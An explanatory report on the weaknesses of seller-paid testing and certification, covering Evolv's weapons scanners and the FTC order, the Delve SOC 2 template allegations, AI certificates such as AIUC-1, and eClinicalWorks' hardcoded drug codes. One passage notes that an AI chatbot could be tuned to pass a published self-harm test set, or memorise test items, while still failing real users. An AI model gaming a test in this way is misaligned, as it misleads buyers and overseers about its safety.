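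The security argument has some merit, and BBC News chose not to report which knives got through. But NCS4 could have published the 1.3 without naming any type of knife, and its own evaluators, who worked in security, had recommended openness with potential customers. Under the non-disclosure arrangement, buyers also had to know that a second report existed before they could ask for it. WCNC Charlotte reported that the school district in Columbus, where the test took place, did not receive a copy before it bought Evolv scanners. The district in Charlotte, North Carolina, had spent about $16.5 million with Evolv, and neither the district nor the company would say when the district learned of the results. The district said that it knew of the system's strengths and shortcomings by August 2022, and that Evolv had always been open with it.

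NCS4 denied that Evolv had edited the report directly. It said it used tracked changes to collect comments, kept control of the original, and did not alter individual ratings. It also said that its exercises lack the controls needed to validate a product, and that its papers are reports of observations, not endorsements. If that is right, Evolv had no grounds for calling the result "third party validation". NCS4 did not publicly correct that claim, and emails show that it had coordinated publicity with Evolv before the paper came out. NCS4 also confirmed that vendors approve the criteria by which evaluators rate them.

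### The stabbing in Utica

The school board in Utica, New York, bought Express for 13 schools in March 2022, the month NCS4 published its paper. On 31 October a pupil carried a large knife into Proctor High School and stabbed another pupil several times. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that the attacker had walked through the Evolv scanners, part of a $3.7 million system. The BBC says the knife was more than 9 inches long, while the FTC says it was 7 inches. The Intercept (2023) reports that a scanner in the district had earlier identified a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb.

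After the attack the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50%, according to Gizmodo's report on the FTC's court filing. A more sensitive setting catches more knives but also stops more people carrying binders and laptops. If the 50% refers to everyone who walks through, guards at a school of 1,000 pupils would check about 500 of them every morning, leaving little of the promised saving in labour.

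False alarms were also common in a district that was happy with its scanners. Cera and Koppelman, in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, report that in Dorchester County, Maryland, Express raised 33,515 alarms in 145,460 scans over seven months. Guards confirmed weapons in 123 cases. Nearly one scan in four set off an alarm, and guards made about 272 checks for each weapon they found. (An investment fund affiliated with the article's publisher, Hunterbrook Media, owned Evolv shares at the time, so the publisher had no reason to make the figures look bad.)

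Utica replaced the scanners at Proctor with ten metal detectors, a change that cost another $250,000, according to The Intercept. The district kept Express in its other 12 schools because it could not afford to remove it. Its superintendent, Brian Nolan, said staff there later found three more knives on pupils, each time because someone had reported them. Evolv meanwhile changed the headline on its website from "Weapons-Free Zones" to "Safe Zones" and then to "Safer Zones".

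### The FTC's complaint and order

The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024, two years after the stabbing. The first count of its complaint concerned Evolv's claims about what Express could do, and the second concerned the NCS4 test. According to Ferguson's summary, the FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised the test as independent without disclosing that the company had helped design it, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at NCS4's conferences.

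Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the commissioners approved the settlement 5–0. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, the company said that the FTC had looked at past marketing and "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products. The settlement leaves Evolv free to sell Express unchanged, but the complaint criticized the product as well as its marketing, alleging that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average sensitivity settings.

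A court entered the order on 5 December 2024, and its text appears in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs and test results only if it already has evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively. The order does not require Evolv to publish that evidence or commission a new test, and it includes no fine.

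The order gave some schools a way out of their contracts. Evolv had to email schools that signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023 and give them 60 days to cancel. Those that cancelled would owe nothing more after the leaving date they chose, but would get no refund of earlier payments. The order excluded any school or district that had tried Express for at least 30 days first, had bought 15 or more units, or had added units more than 45 days after its first deployment. Presumably such customers had seen enough of the scanner to judge it, although a 30-day trial shows much more about false alarms on items such as laptops than about whether the scanner detects knives. Utica, which the FTC used as an example, seems to have missed the window by a few weeks because its board bought the scanners in March 2022.

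Two of the commissioners who had voted for the settlement disagreed about the right to cancel. The FTC sued under a provision that allows it to seek injunctions, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2021 that this provision does not allow it to recover money for past deception. Ferguson thought the right to cancel was lawful, but at "the very edge" of the agency's authority. He reasoned that the deception was continuing because Evolv was still threatening to enforce contracts it had won by misrepresentation, and that an order to stop collecting future fees counts as an injunction because it returns no money already paid. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), Holyoak supported the complaint but dissented on this point. She argued that the contracts contained no right to cancel, so the FTC was rewriting them and giving schools a refund under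 another name. Neither commissioner thought the FTC could have recovered what the schools had already paid.

### Why most schools stayed

Evolv (2025) announced that 65 school customers, with 237 scanners, were eligible to cancel. Five canceled contracts for 24 scanners, which brought Evolv about $445,000 a year, and asked to keep using them until the end of the school year. Four of the 65 had bought more scanners since the settlement. Evolv estimated that the eligible contracts accounted for about 4% of its recurring revenue.

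Some schools had good reasons to keep the scanner. The security director of a district in Madera, California, told Cera and Koppelman that Evolv had been open about the scanner's limits, but that the district had still asked law enforcement officers to walk through it with "every weapon imaginable". A New Mexico district said its security staff routinely tested the equipment. Tests like these use the school's own settings and doors, so they are more useful to the school than a score from a stadium. People also pass through Express faster than through an ordinary metal detector, and it shows guards where to search. A school that gave it up would have to pay for a replacement, as Utica did.

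Other reasons for keeping the scanners are weaker evidence that they work. Charlotte recorded 31 guns on its campuses in the 2021–22 school year and only three by the time of WCNC Charlotte's report the following year, after the scanners had replaced random searches. Pupils may have stopped bringing guns, but a scanner that missed guns would also reduce the number found, and the district had no count of the ones that got through. Utica discovered its scanner's weakness through a stabbing, and few of the 60 schools would have had one.

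Warnings did not always change what districts did. Motherboard reported, in an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that another school district had warned Charlotte before it signed its contract. Express had missed a Glock pistol at the setting that district used every day. Government Technology reported that Baltimore's schools signed a four-year deal worth $5.46 million while the FTC was still investigating. In Louisville, Kentucky, Louisville Public Media (2023) found emails showing that officials had let Evolv help write the district's proposal for weapons detection. Months later, a company that resells Evolv's scanners won a two-year contract worth $11.7 million. A competitor said the district had shut out its cheaper system, while district leaders called the process fair. If Louisville Public Media's account of the emails is right, Evolv helped set the requirements for the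 purchase as well as the criteria for the test.

### The testing Evolv cites now

Evolv overstated British testing of Express as well as NCS4's. In February 2024 the company announced that Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on physical security, was among several testers that had found Express "highly effective" at detecting firearms and many other weapons. The BBC established that NPSA does not do this kind of testing. Evolv then changed the wording to say that an independent British company had "tested and validated" the system against NPSA standards. The company, Metrix NDT, told the BBC that it had carried out tests but that it was "not correct" to say it had validated anything, as Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports. NPSA's *Discriminative Metal Detection Systems Test Method* sets out how to test scanners like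 Express so that buyers can compare them, but it has no minimum score, so a scanner cannot pass or fail. Buyers are supposed to judge the results for themselves, so they need access to them.

Evolv's website now lists four outside testers. One is the Transportation Security Administration, the US agency responsible for airport security. Two others, the National Safe Skies Alliance and a Department of Homeland Security laboratory, tested Express in 2024 and 2025 respectively. "Authorized entities" can ask these two testers for their reports, but Evolv does not say whether a school counts as one. The fourth is Metrix NDT, whose test Evolv commissioned. Evolv can show that report to customers and prospective customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement. This is better than in 2022, since Evolv says which test it commissioned and who can ask for each report, but a school that signs could not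 then discuss the results freely with a neighbouring district.

Evolv also advertises a designation under the SAFETY Act, a US law on anti-terrorism technology. Evolv's *Third-Party Testing* presents the designation as "validating its reliability at detecting concealed weapons". SecurityInfoWatch describes the law as meant to encourage companies to deploy such technology. The designation gives a school no detection rate, and because it can limit the seller's legal liability, it may weaken the school's position in a lawsuit against Evolv.

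More schools may soon have to weigh this evidence. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reported in March that lawmakers in at least three states were considering bills to require weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools. Evolv now describes Express more modestly, and its latest annual report lists firearms, improvised explosives and "large tactical knives" as the intended targets. But a sales brief with a 2026 copyright date, on the website of the security software company Omnigo, still promises "consistent detection". In a footnote to that claim, Evolv cites its own testing and three outside testers, including NCS4.

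## Software security audits and the Delve allegations

NCS4 wrote its own rules for the Evolv exercise, so Evolv could help choose the criteria and revise the text. Stricter rules apply to SOC 2 reports, the documents AI vendors most often show schools and clinics. Only a licensed accountant who is independent of the company being examined may issue one. In March 2026, however, an anonymous employee of a former customer accused Delve, a start-up that helps software companies obtain these reports, of producing hundreds of them from a single template.

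### What a SOC 2 report covers

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. A control is a safeguard or routine, such as cancelling a departing employee's password the same day. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice-president Amy Pawlicki explains that SOC 2 is not a certification. A certified public accountant (CPA) examines the company's evidence and gives an opinion, with the same level of assurance as a financial statement audit. A vendor that calls itself "SOC 2 certified" is using the wrong word, and a clinic can learn much less from the badge on the vendor's website than from the report.

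The vendor decides which of five subjects the accountant examines: security, availability (whether the system is running when customers need it), processing integrity (whether it handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Security is the usual minimum, so two vendors with the same badge may have had very different examinations. A clinic worried about recordings of its patients can check whether the report also covers confidentiality and privacy.

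In a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls are suitably designed as of a single date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. A vendor could get a clean Type I report for a rule that departing employees lose access within a day, and then never apply it. For a product already in use, a clinic should ask for a Type II report.

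| Part of the report | Who writes it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Auditor's opinion | Accountant | The firm's name, the dates covered, and whether the opinion is clean ("unqualified") or identifies a serious problem ("qualified" or "adverse") |
| 2. Management's assertion | Vendor | A signed promise that the vendor's description is accurate |
| 3. System description | Vendor | Whether it covers the product on offer, and which suppliers it leaves out |
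| 4. Controls, tests and results | Vendor lists the controls; accountant writes the tests and results | How the accountant tested each control, and any exceptions |
| 5. Other information | Vendor | Explanations that the accountant has not examined |

A clinic with an hour to spare should spend most of it on parts 3 and 4. If a note-taker sends recordings to a model developer, the vendor can leave the developer's controls outside the scope, in which case the clinic will also need the developer's own report. An exception in part 4 is a case where a control failed the accountant's test. For instance, the accountant might check 25 departing employees and find that two kept their access for a week. A few exceptions need not rule a vendor out, and they show that the accountant checked. Even if the accountant had found none among those 25, the rule of three implies that the true failure rate could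 still be more than 10%. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* also warns of tests that rely too heavily on inquiry, meaning that the accountant asked the vendor and accepted the answer.

A SOC 2 report covers a company's controls over its systems and data, not how an AI model behaves. An accountant could honestly give a clean opinion on a vendor whose AI note-taker omits allergies or whose chatbot encourages self-harm. SOC 2's processing integrity category comes closest to the clinic's worry, but the accountant still tests the vendor's controls against the vendor's own specification. Those tests might show that the vendor has a routine for checking notes, but not that the notes are right.

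### Who checks the accountants

Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports must undergo peer review, in which another firm examines a sample of their work and their quality controls. The rating is pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail. Reviews normally take place about every three years, but a firm's first is due 18 months after it enrols, so a new firm can issue reports for that long before its first review. The firm under review normally chooses and pays the reviewer, so peer review is a seller-pays arrangement too.

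Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, looked up the review records of 261 firms that do SOC 2 work. Of these, 193 had published a clean pass, seven had passed with deficiencies and four had failed. Another 31 had completed a review but kept the rating private, 17 had reviews that were old or overdue, and nine had never had one. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, a competitor of Delve, and published the figures a week after the accusations, but anyone can check them in the AICPA's public search.

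Ratings are private by default, and more than half of the 24,041 accounting firms in the database keep them private, so a private rating is not much of a warning in general. Most SOC 2 firms publish theirs, so a buyer has more reason to ask why one has not. Posted information was also late and sometimes inaccurate, according to the New York State Education Department (2026), whose oversight committee monitors peer review in the state.

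Buyers may also look for a credential that doesn't exist. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, recommends checking an auditor's "AICPA accreditation status". But state boards, not the AICPA, license accountants, and Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists "AICPA-approved" as an example of a misstated credential. A school should instead look up the firm's state licence and peer review listing. A firm with no listing may not be enrolled in peer review.

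### The leaked drafts

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 to build Delve, which soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Their first product was an AI note-taker for doctors. They then switched to software that helps companies prepare for security audits, and promised to cut months of work to days.

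In late December 2025, several hundred Delve customers received an email saying that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports open to the public. Kaushik replied that human error had exposed links to draft reports, but that the email's claims were false and customers' audits were valid. The anonymous accuser, DeepDelver, then analysed the leaked files with people at other Delve customers (*Delve*, 2026).

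DeepDelver searched the 494 SOC 2 reports in the files for typical passages. It found the same sentence about scanning devices for threats in 493 of them, a garbled sentence about "cloud architecture including database" also in 493, and an ungrammatical one about security policies in 492. According to DeepDelver, the only parts specific to a customer were a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and a chart of key staff. The shared sentences prove that the reports used a common template. That would be unremarkable in the parts that a vendor writes with the help of its software, but not in the accountant's tests and results.

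DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote those as well. Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion while the customer's details were still blank. If so, someone wrote the opinion before the auditor could have known what the company did.

All 259 Type II reports contained the same results, and copying is by far the most likely explanation. In every report, the auditor could not test certain controls because the company had had no security incident, no significant change among key staff and no departing customer during the period. If 90% of companies got through any three months without a significant change among key staff, the chance that all 259 would do so is 0.9^259, or about 1 in 700 billion. Even at 99%, the chance would be only about 7%. Every report also paired a control on cybersecurity insurance with a result about security incidents, and the result had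 a word missing in the same place each time.

Copied drafts do not prove that the auditors did no work, because an honest auditor could run real tests and rewrite a bad draft before signing. DeepDelver's claim that the auditors simply signed rests partly on experience as a customer. According to DeepDelver, Delve supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and recorded security training and background checks for employees who had done neither. Delve also approved DeepDelver's company as compliant with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, although some of its laptops had no disk encryption. The company's public "trust page" listed a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, that nobody had carried out. DeepDelver is anonymous and was an unhappy customer, but also admits that the company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet about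 false answers to its own clients, and people rarely invent such details about themselves.

According to DeepDelver, more than 99% of Delve's customers in the previous six months had used one of two audit firms, Accorp or Gradient. Delve advertised US-based auditors. The American Bazaar reports that DeepDelver described the two firms as parts of one operation, mainly in India with only a nominal American presence.

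### Delve's reply

Delve called the post misleading. It told customers and the press that it was an "automation platform" and that independent auditors, not Delve, issued the compliance reports. Customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network, whose members it said were established firms that other platforms also used. It denied supplying fake evidence and said it gave customers templates for documenting their procedures, as its competitors did.

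A software platform and an auditor are legally distinct, because only the accountant's signature makes the document a SOC 2 report. If the allegations are true, this distinction does not help Delve much, because Delve wrote parts of the report that only the auditor may write. A vendor may use a template for its own policies, but test results should be written only after the test.

Within weeks, Delve said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, according to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of an early April TechCrunch report. Kaushik admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its standards. This is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier assurance about its auditors, though it is not an admission of fraud.

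### Lawsuits and professional discipline

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it by early April. A lawsuit also arose indirectly from an attack on LiteLLM, a free software library that many AI products use. The library's maker had obtained its SOC 2 report through Delve. On 27 March attackers published tampered versions of LiteLLM, and thousands of companies downloaded them in about 40 minutes. One of those companies was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies.

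Heidi White and Kristen Beltran sued Mercor, LiteLLM's maker and Delve in a federal court in Texas. In their amended complaint, dated 5 April, they allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance news site, lists five class actions over the breach and describes this as the only one that names Delve. Mercor was never a Delve customer, so the plaintiffs have to prove a long chain of causation, which presumably includes showing that a real audit would have stopped thieves from taking the credentials that let them publish the tampered versions. Chio (2026) noted in May, in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, that the allegations against Delve remained unproven.

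As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public licence action, criminal charge or government investigation over Delve, although accountancy boards often keep complaints confidential. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, an accountant's commentary, points to a gap in oversight. State boards govern individual accountants, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) steps in when public companies are involved, but it is less clear who checks the reports that private companies use to win contracts. Most small AI vendors that sell to schools are private.

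The AICPA has responded mainly through peer review. Pawlicki said that accountants who sign boilerplate reports without doing the work should expect deficiencies in their reviews, and that unlicensed people who pose as CPAs and sign such reports are breaking state law. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a May 2026 alert told reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough, and that if they see signs of trouble they should compare several, often about five. The AICPA planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews of SOC 2 firms in June. A firm that does badly may have to revise its quality controls or pay an outsider to check completed work, which are corrective steps rather than punishments. The AICPA has also proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, the Journal of Accountancy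 reports.

### Why buyers did not notice

Each buyer normally sees one report from each vendor, and a copied report looks normal on its own. SOC 2 reports are confidential, so customers of different vendors have little chance to compare them. People inside the profession could see more. In *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in February, a month before DeepDelver's post, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman complained of template reports: "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same". O'Brien's employer competes with the cheap firms, but the AICPA also raised concerns. Grant Thornton, another audit firm, describes an AICPA alert that some software platforms listed audit providers who did not appear to be licensed accounting firms.

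Many buyers also did not read the reports. DeepDelver found that quite a few large customers never looked at the report or trust page of DeepDelver's company. Chio, who runs a vendor risk assessment business, describes buyers who relax once a vendor hands over the document. Stricter customers asked DeepDelver's company for its penetration test report and latest risk assessment. It could not answer honestly without endangering the sales, and it lost several. The customers' request did not uncover what DeepDelver later alleged, but it was enough to expose problems at a vendor that had passed its audit, and a clinic could make the same request by email.

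Price was another clue, though mainly to the companies buying the audits. Delve quoted DeepDelver's company $15,000 and came down to $6,000 when the company threatened to go elsewhere. That price covered the SOC 2 work, help with ISO 27001 (an international standard for information security) and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee went to the penetration test, it would come to $30 an hour. But a vendor that wants to close a sale has no reason to pay more for a thorough audit when a lax auditor supplies the same clean opinion. An auditor who charges for real work then loses business, much as careful sellers do in Akerlof's market for used cars. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, said that middle-sized accounting firms were facing intense fee pressure.

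The platforms create another conflict of interest. An auditor who gives a vendor an unfavorable opinion can lose that client, but one who gets most clients through a single platform can lose nearly all of them. In its ethics guidance, the AICPA warns accountants about platforms that supply a large share of their clients, impose deadlines, or set the audit fee as part of a package they sell. It adds that a fee set by the platform may impair the auditor's independence.

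Nobody was regularly retesting samples of finished audits. Peer reviewers come about once every three years and examine the accountant's files, but they do not go back to the vendor to see whether the controls exist. A backcheck, in which a second party repeats the measurement unannounced, would test the controls directly. Researchers tried backchecks with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

Audits of public companies get more scrutiny because a federal regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects them. Oliver cites BF Borgers, an accounting firm that the SEC charged with fabricating audit documents in more than 1,500 filings. Inspectors had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 Borgers audits they examined. Sampling revealed the problems, but Oliver adds that the firm faced little penalty for years, so inspection without consequences was not enough either.

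### Certificates for AI

Several newer certificates deal with AI itself. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities for its AI work, assess risks and effects on people, keep records and correct problems. An auditor from a certification body, which the organisation chooses and pays, checks whether it does these things. Certificates usually last three years, with yearly follow-up visits. National accreditation bodies vet the certification bodies, but accreditation is not compulsory, so a buyer should ask whether the certifier has it.

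The standard sets no minimum accuracy for any product. A company that makes a note-taking tool could hold the certificate because it has a sound procedure for deciding how many errors are acceptable, but the number it accepts might still be too high for a clinic. The vendor also defines which of its activities the certificate covers, so a school should check that the scope includes the chatbot it is buying and not just the vendor's internal use of AI.

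AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as looking up a record and sending a reply. Its requirements cover subjects including data and privacy, security, safety, reliability and accountability. Outside auditors examine the applicant's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent fail, for example by getting it to leak data or produce harmful answers. The applicant pays for certification. The insurance could give AIUC a reason to reject bad products if AIUC loses money when a certified product causes harm.

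The AICPA and AIUC now offer a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls together with an AIUC-1 certification of its AI agent, with quarterly retesting as risks change (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so he has an interest in the product's success. Even so, the offering fills a large gap in SOC 2 because someone tests what the AI does. Vendors can also swap the underlying model, so a three-month-old result is more useful than a year-old one.

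| | What the assessor examines | Who examines it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type II | Chosen controls on security and data, over a period | Licensed accounting firm | The vendor |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages its AI work | Certification body | The organisation seeking the certificate |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's safeguards and its behaviour in tests | Outside auditors and technical testers | The company seeking the certificate |
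| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Both of these, with tests of the agent repeated every quarter | Accounting firm for the SOC 2 part; auditors and testers for AIUC-1 | The company seeking both |

The seller pays in all of these arrangements, and the joint offering makes the accountant no more independent of the client than an ordinary SOC 2 examination does. Desai herself warns that when a developer and an evaluator agree on a narrow scope, customers may mistake a favourable report for a broader endorsement. Retesting can still miss rare errors. By the rule of three, if testers find no harmful conversations in 1,000, a school whose pupils hold 10,000 conversations a term could still expect up to 30 harmful ones. To use the certificate, the school needs to know how many conversations the testers ran, whether any resembled its pupils' questions, and how many failed before the vendor passed.

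## Government certification of medical record software

Vendors of electronic health record software also pay for their own certificates, but in the United States the federal government writes the criteria and decides who may do the testing. A vendor therefore cannot write its own test the way Evolv largely did. In 2017, however, the Justice Department accused one of the country's largest record vendors of passing the government's test for a capability its software lacked.

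### How the programme works

In 2009 Congress set out to move doctors and hospitals from paper to electronic records, using what the law firm Ropes & Gray (2017) calls "financial carrots and sticks". The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) offered payments to clinics that adopted certified software and showed "meaningful use" of it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), an agency within HHS, sets the certification criteria and authorises private bodies to test and certify products. A vendor attests that its product meets the criteria, then pays one of these bodies to test it.

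ONC describes the programme as voluntary, but hospitals and clinicians must use certified software to take part in several payment programmes under Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. In 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians reported having certified software, according to ASTP/ONC (2025), as the agency was then called. A vendor without a certificate has few potential customers. For a clinic, certification is an assurance that the software does certain things and that the clinic will qualify for federal money.

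### Sixteen drug codes

On 31 May 2017 the Justice Department announced that eClinicalWorks, a Massachusetts company, and some of its employees would pay $155 million to settle a lawsuit over its software's certification. The company and three of its founders were jointly liable for $154.92 million, a developer owed $50,000, and two project managers owed $15,000 each. According to the law firm Calfee, the company claimed more than 850,000 users and had revenues of over $440 million in 2016, so the settlement was about a third of a year's revenue.

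The central allegation concerned drug codes. To be certified, software had to use a standard set of codes that let different computer systems identify the same drug. A working product looks up any code in a complete database. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* explains that eClinicalWorks instead typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its software, a shortcut called hardcoding. The tester saw the right code every time, although the software could not look up any others.

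The government also alleged that the software kept an inaccurate audit log, the record of what each user does in the system. In certain situations it did not reliably record orders for scans or check for drug interactions. It also failed the requirement to let a clinic move its patients' data to another vendor's product. The government alleged that the company hid these failings from its certifier and paid kickbacks to certain customers for promoting its product. A clinic that asked a colleague for a recommendation could therefore have been asking someone the company had paid to promote the software.

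eClinicalWorks settled without admitting liability, as Gottlieb, Maida and Polacheck (2017), in *FCA Settlement Raises Questions For Health IT Industry*, report. The Justice Department itself says the claims "are allegations only", and no court ruled on them. The size of the payment is not proof either. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a court triple the damages, so even a company with a reasonable defence has a strong motive to settle. But the allegation about the 16 codes is very specific, and someone could check it by reading the software's source code.

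Brendan Delaney, a software technician working for New York City, noticed the problems while installing the system for prisoners' health care at the Rikers Island jail. The certifier had not found them. Delaney sued on the government's behalf, as the Act allows, and received about $30 million of the settlement. Like DeepDelver, Delaney worked for a customer and had the technical skill to see that the product did not match its paperwork. A four-doctor clinic rarely employs anyone with that skill.

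### How to pass a test known in advance

A test of 16 drug codes is useful to a buyer only if those 16 represent the thousands that nobody tested. If the tester picks the 16 at random on the day, software that can handle half of all codes has a 0.5^16 chance of passing, or about 1 in 65,000, and software that contains only 16 typed-in codes has practically no chance. If the vendor knows the 16 codes beforehand, both products can pass every time, as can one that handles every code, so a pass no longer helps a buyer tell them apart.

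A reliable test needs enough questions as well as unpredictable ones. Software that handles 90% of codes would still pass a test of 16 random codes about 19% of the time, and software that handles 99% would pass 85% of the time.

Vendors still need to know what a test requires, so testers usually publish the ability they will test but keep the questions secret. A vendor knows, for example, that its software must retrieve any drug code, but not which codes the tester will ask for. Testers can also examine the copy installed at a customer's site, which may differ from the one the vendor sent for testing. Delaney was in effect doing this at Rikers Island.

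Designing to the test does not have to involve fraud. Carmakers strengthen the parts of a car that a crash test will hit. An AI vendor could similarly adjust its chatbot until it safely answers all 200 questions in a published set about self-harm, but a pupil who words a question differently might still get a dangerous reply. This can also happen by accident, because the web text used to train a model may include the test and its answers. It is also harder to detect in AI than in ordinary software. Anyone who reads the source code can find 16 typed-in drug codes, but no line of code shows that a trained model has memorised a test.

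### What happened to the clinics

The legal blog Healthcare Law Insights points out that clinics had relied on eClinicalWorks' assertion that its software met the federal criteria. Based on the certificate, they told the government that they were using compliant technology and collected incentive payments. If the allegations were true, those claims were false and the vendor had caused its customers to make them. The False Claims Act covers people who knowingly submit false claims or knowingly cause others to submit them, so a clinic that trusted the certificate in good faith had not broken it, and the government pursued the vendor.

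The clinics received none of the settlement money, which went to the United States and Delaney, but they benefited from a five-year agreement between eClinicalWorks and the HHS inspector general. The company had to give customers free software updates, tell them promptly about safety problems and keep a full list of those problems on its customer website. It also had to transfer the data of any clinic that wanted to leave to another vendor without charge. Without that last term, the alleged fault in data transfer could have kept clinics on software they had reason to abandon.

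The agreement also required the company to hire an outside organisation to assess its software quality controls. The company still paid the assessor, but the assessor had to send its written reports to both the inspector general and the company twice a year. Private edits like those in the Evolv case would have been much riskier under that arrangement.

Neither Pieces nor Workado had to pay anything because of its advertised figures. eClinicalWorks paid $155 million because its misleading certificate led to false claims for federal subsidies, and because the False Claims Act rewards people who report such claims. A clinic that buys an AI note-taker with its own money makes no claim on public funds, so the Act offers no reward like the $30 million in the eClinicalWorks case for reporting the vendor.

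### Facts that vendors had to supply about AI

Record vendors also supply predictive tools, such as alerts that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. ONC brought these tools into the certification programme with the HTI-1 rule, finalised in December 2023. The requirements for them took effect on 1 January 2025 (ONC, 2023). HHS wanted clinical users to have a "consistent, baseline set of information" for judging the algorithms they rely on (Health IT Answers, *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*).

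HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy for predictive tools, but it required the software to show users 31 facts about each one. ONC called these facts source attributes, and many people call the full set a model card. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic essay on medical AI, lists the main subjects the facts cover, which match questions a clinic might have.

| What the vendor had to disclose | What a clinic could ask itself |
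|---|---|
| Who built the tool and who paid for it | Does anyone profit from what it recommends? |
| Intended use and patients | Are our patients the kind it was built for? |
| Known risks and limits | When should we ignore it? |
| Training data | Did it learn from patients like ours? |
| Validation and performance | How often is it wrong, and who measured that? |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Will anyone notice if it gets worse? |

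Vendors also had to apply risk management to these predictive tools, which were broadly defined as technology that learns relationships from example data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis in support of a decision. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that the definition did not depend on the risk of the use. A tool that suggests when to schedule a routine follow-up could need the same 31 facts as a sepsis alert.

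The rule was narrow in other ways. According to the law firm Covington (2026), vendors had to supply the facts only for tools that came as part of certified software. A clinic that bought an AI note-taker from a separate start-up therefore could not count on receiving any. If another company's tool ran inside the record system and its facts were missing, the software did not have to show this, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. The disclosures went to users, not the public, so a clinic still choosing between two products had to ask each vendor for them. HTI-1's standardised disclosures were easier to compare than advertisements but no more independent, because vendors supplied the figures themselves.

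### The repeal

In December 2025 ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, including the one on predictive tools. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removed only 14. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final rule left 39 criteria intact and preserved the basic privacy and security requirements. The proposal would have dropped the criteria on audit logs, one of the functions that eClinicalWorks allegedly got wrong. But ONC did remove both the 31 facts and the risk management duty for AI, as proposed.

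The agency argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance work discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit at the proposal stage. The EHR Association, which represents record vendors, welcomed several of the changes, though EHR Association (2026) did not mention the model cards.

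HHS values the savings from the final rule at $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year. For the original proposal, ONC (2025) estimated that developers would save more than 1.4 million hours in the first year, an average of 4,000 each, which implies about 350 developers. If the same number share the final rule's savings, each would save roughly $300,000 a year. That is a large sum for a small company, and high fixed costs tend to protect large vendors from new rivals. But the estimates cover every criterion that the rule cuts or revises, so they do not show how much the AI disclosures cost.

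### Whether the rule was worth keeping

Most of the public comments on removing the model cards opposed it, and some argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers. Doctors on a night shift may never open a model card, but the people who choose, approve and monitor software can use it. Nonalgorithmic adds that a card lets a hospital compare what the vendor promised with what the tool later does. This is a good answer to ONC's evidence, because a card that one buying committee reads once can affect thousands of patients. It is less convincing for a four-doctor clinic, where the doctors choose the software themselves.

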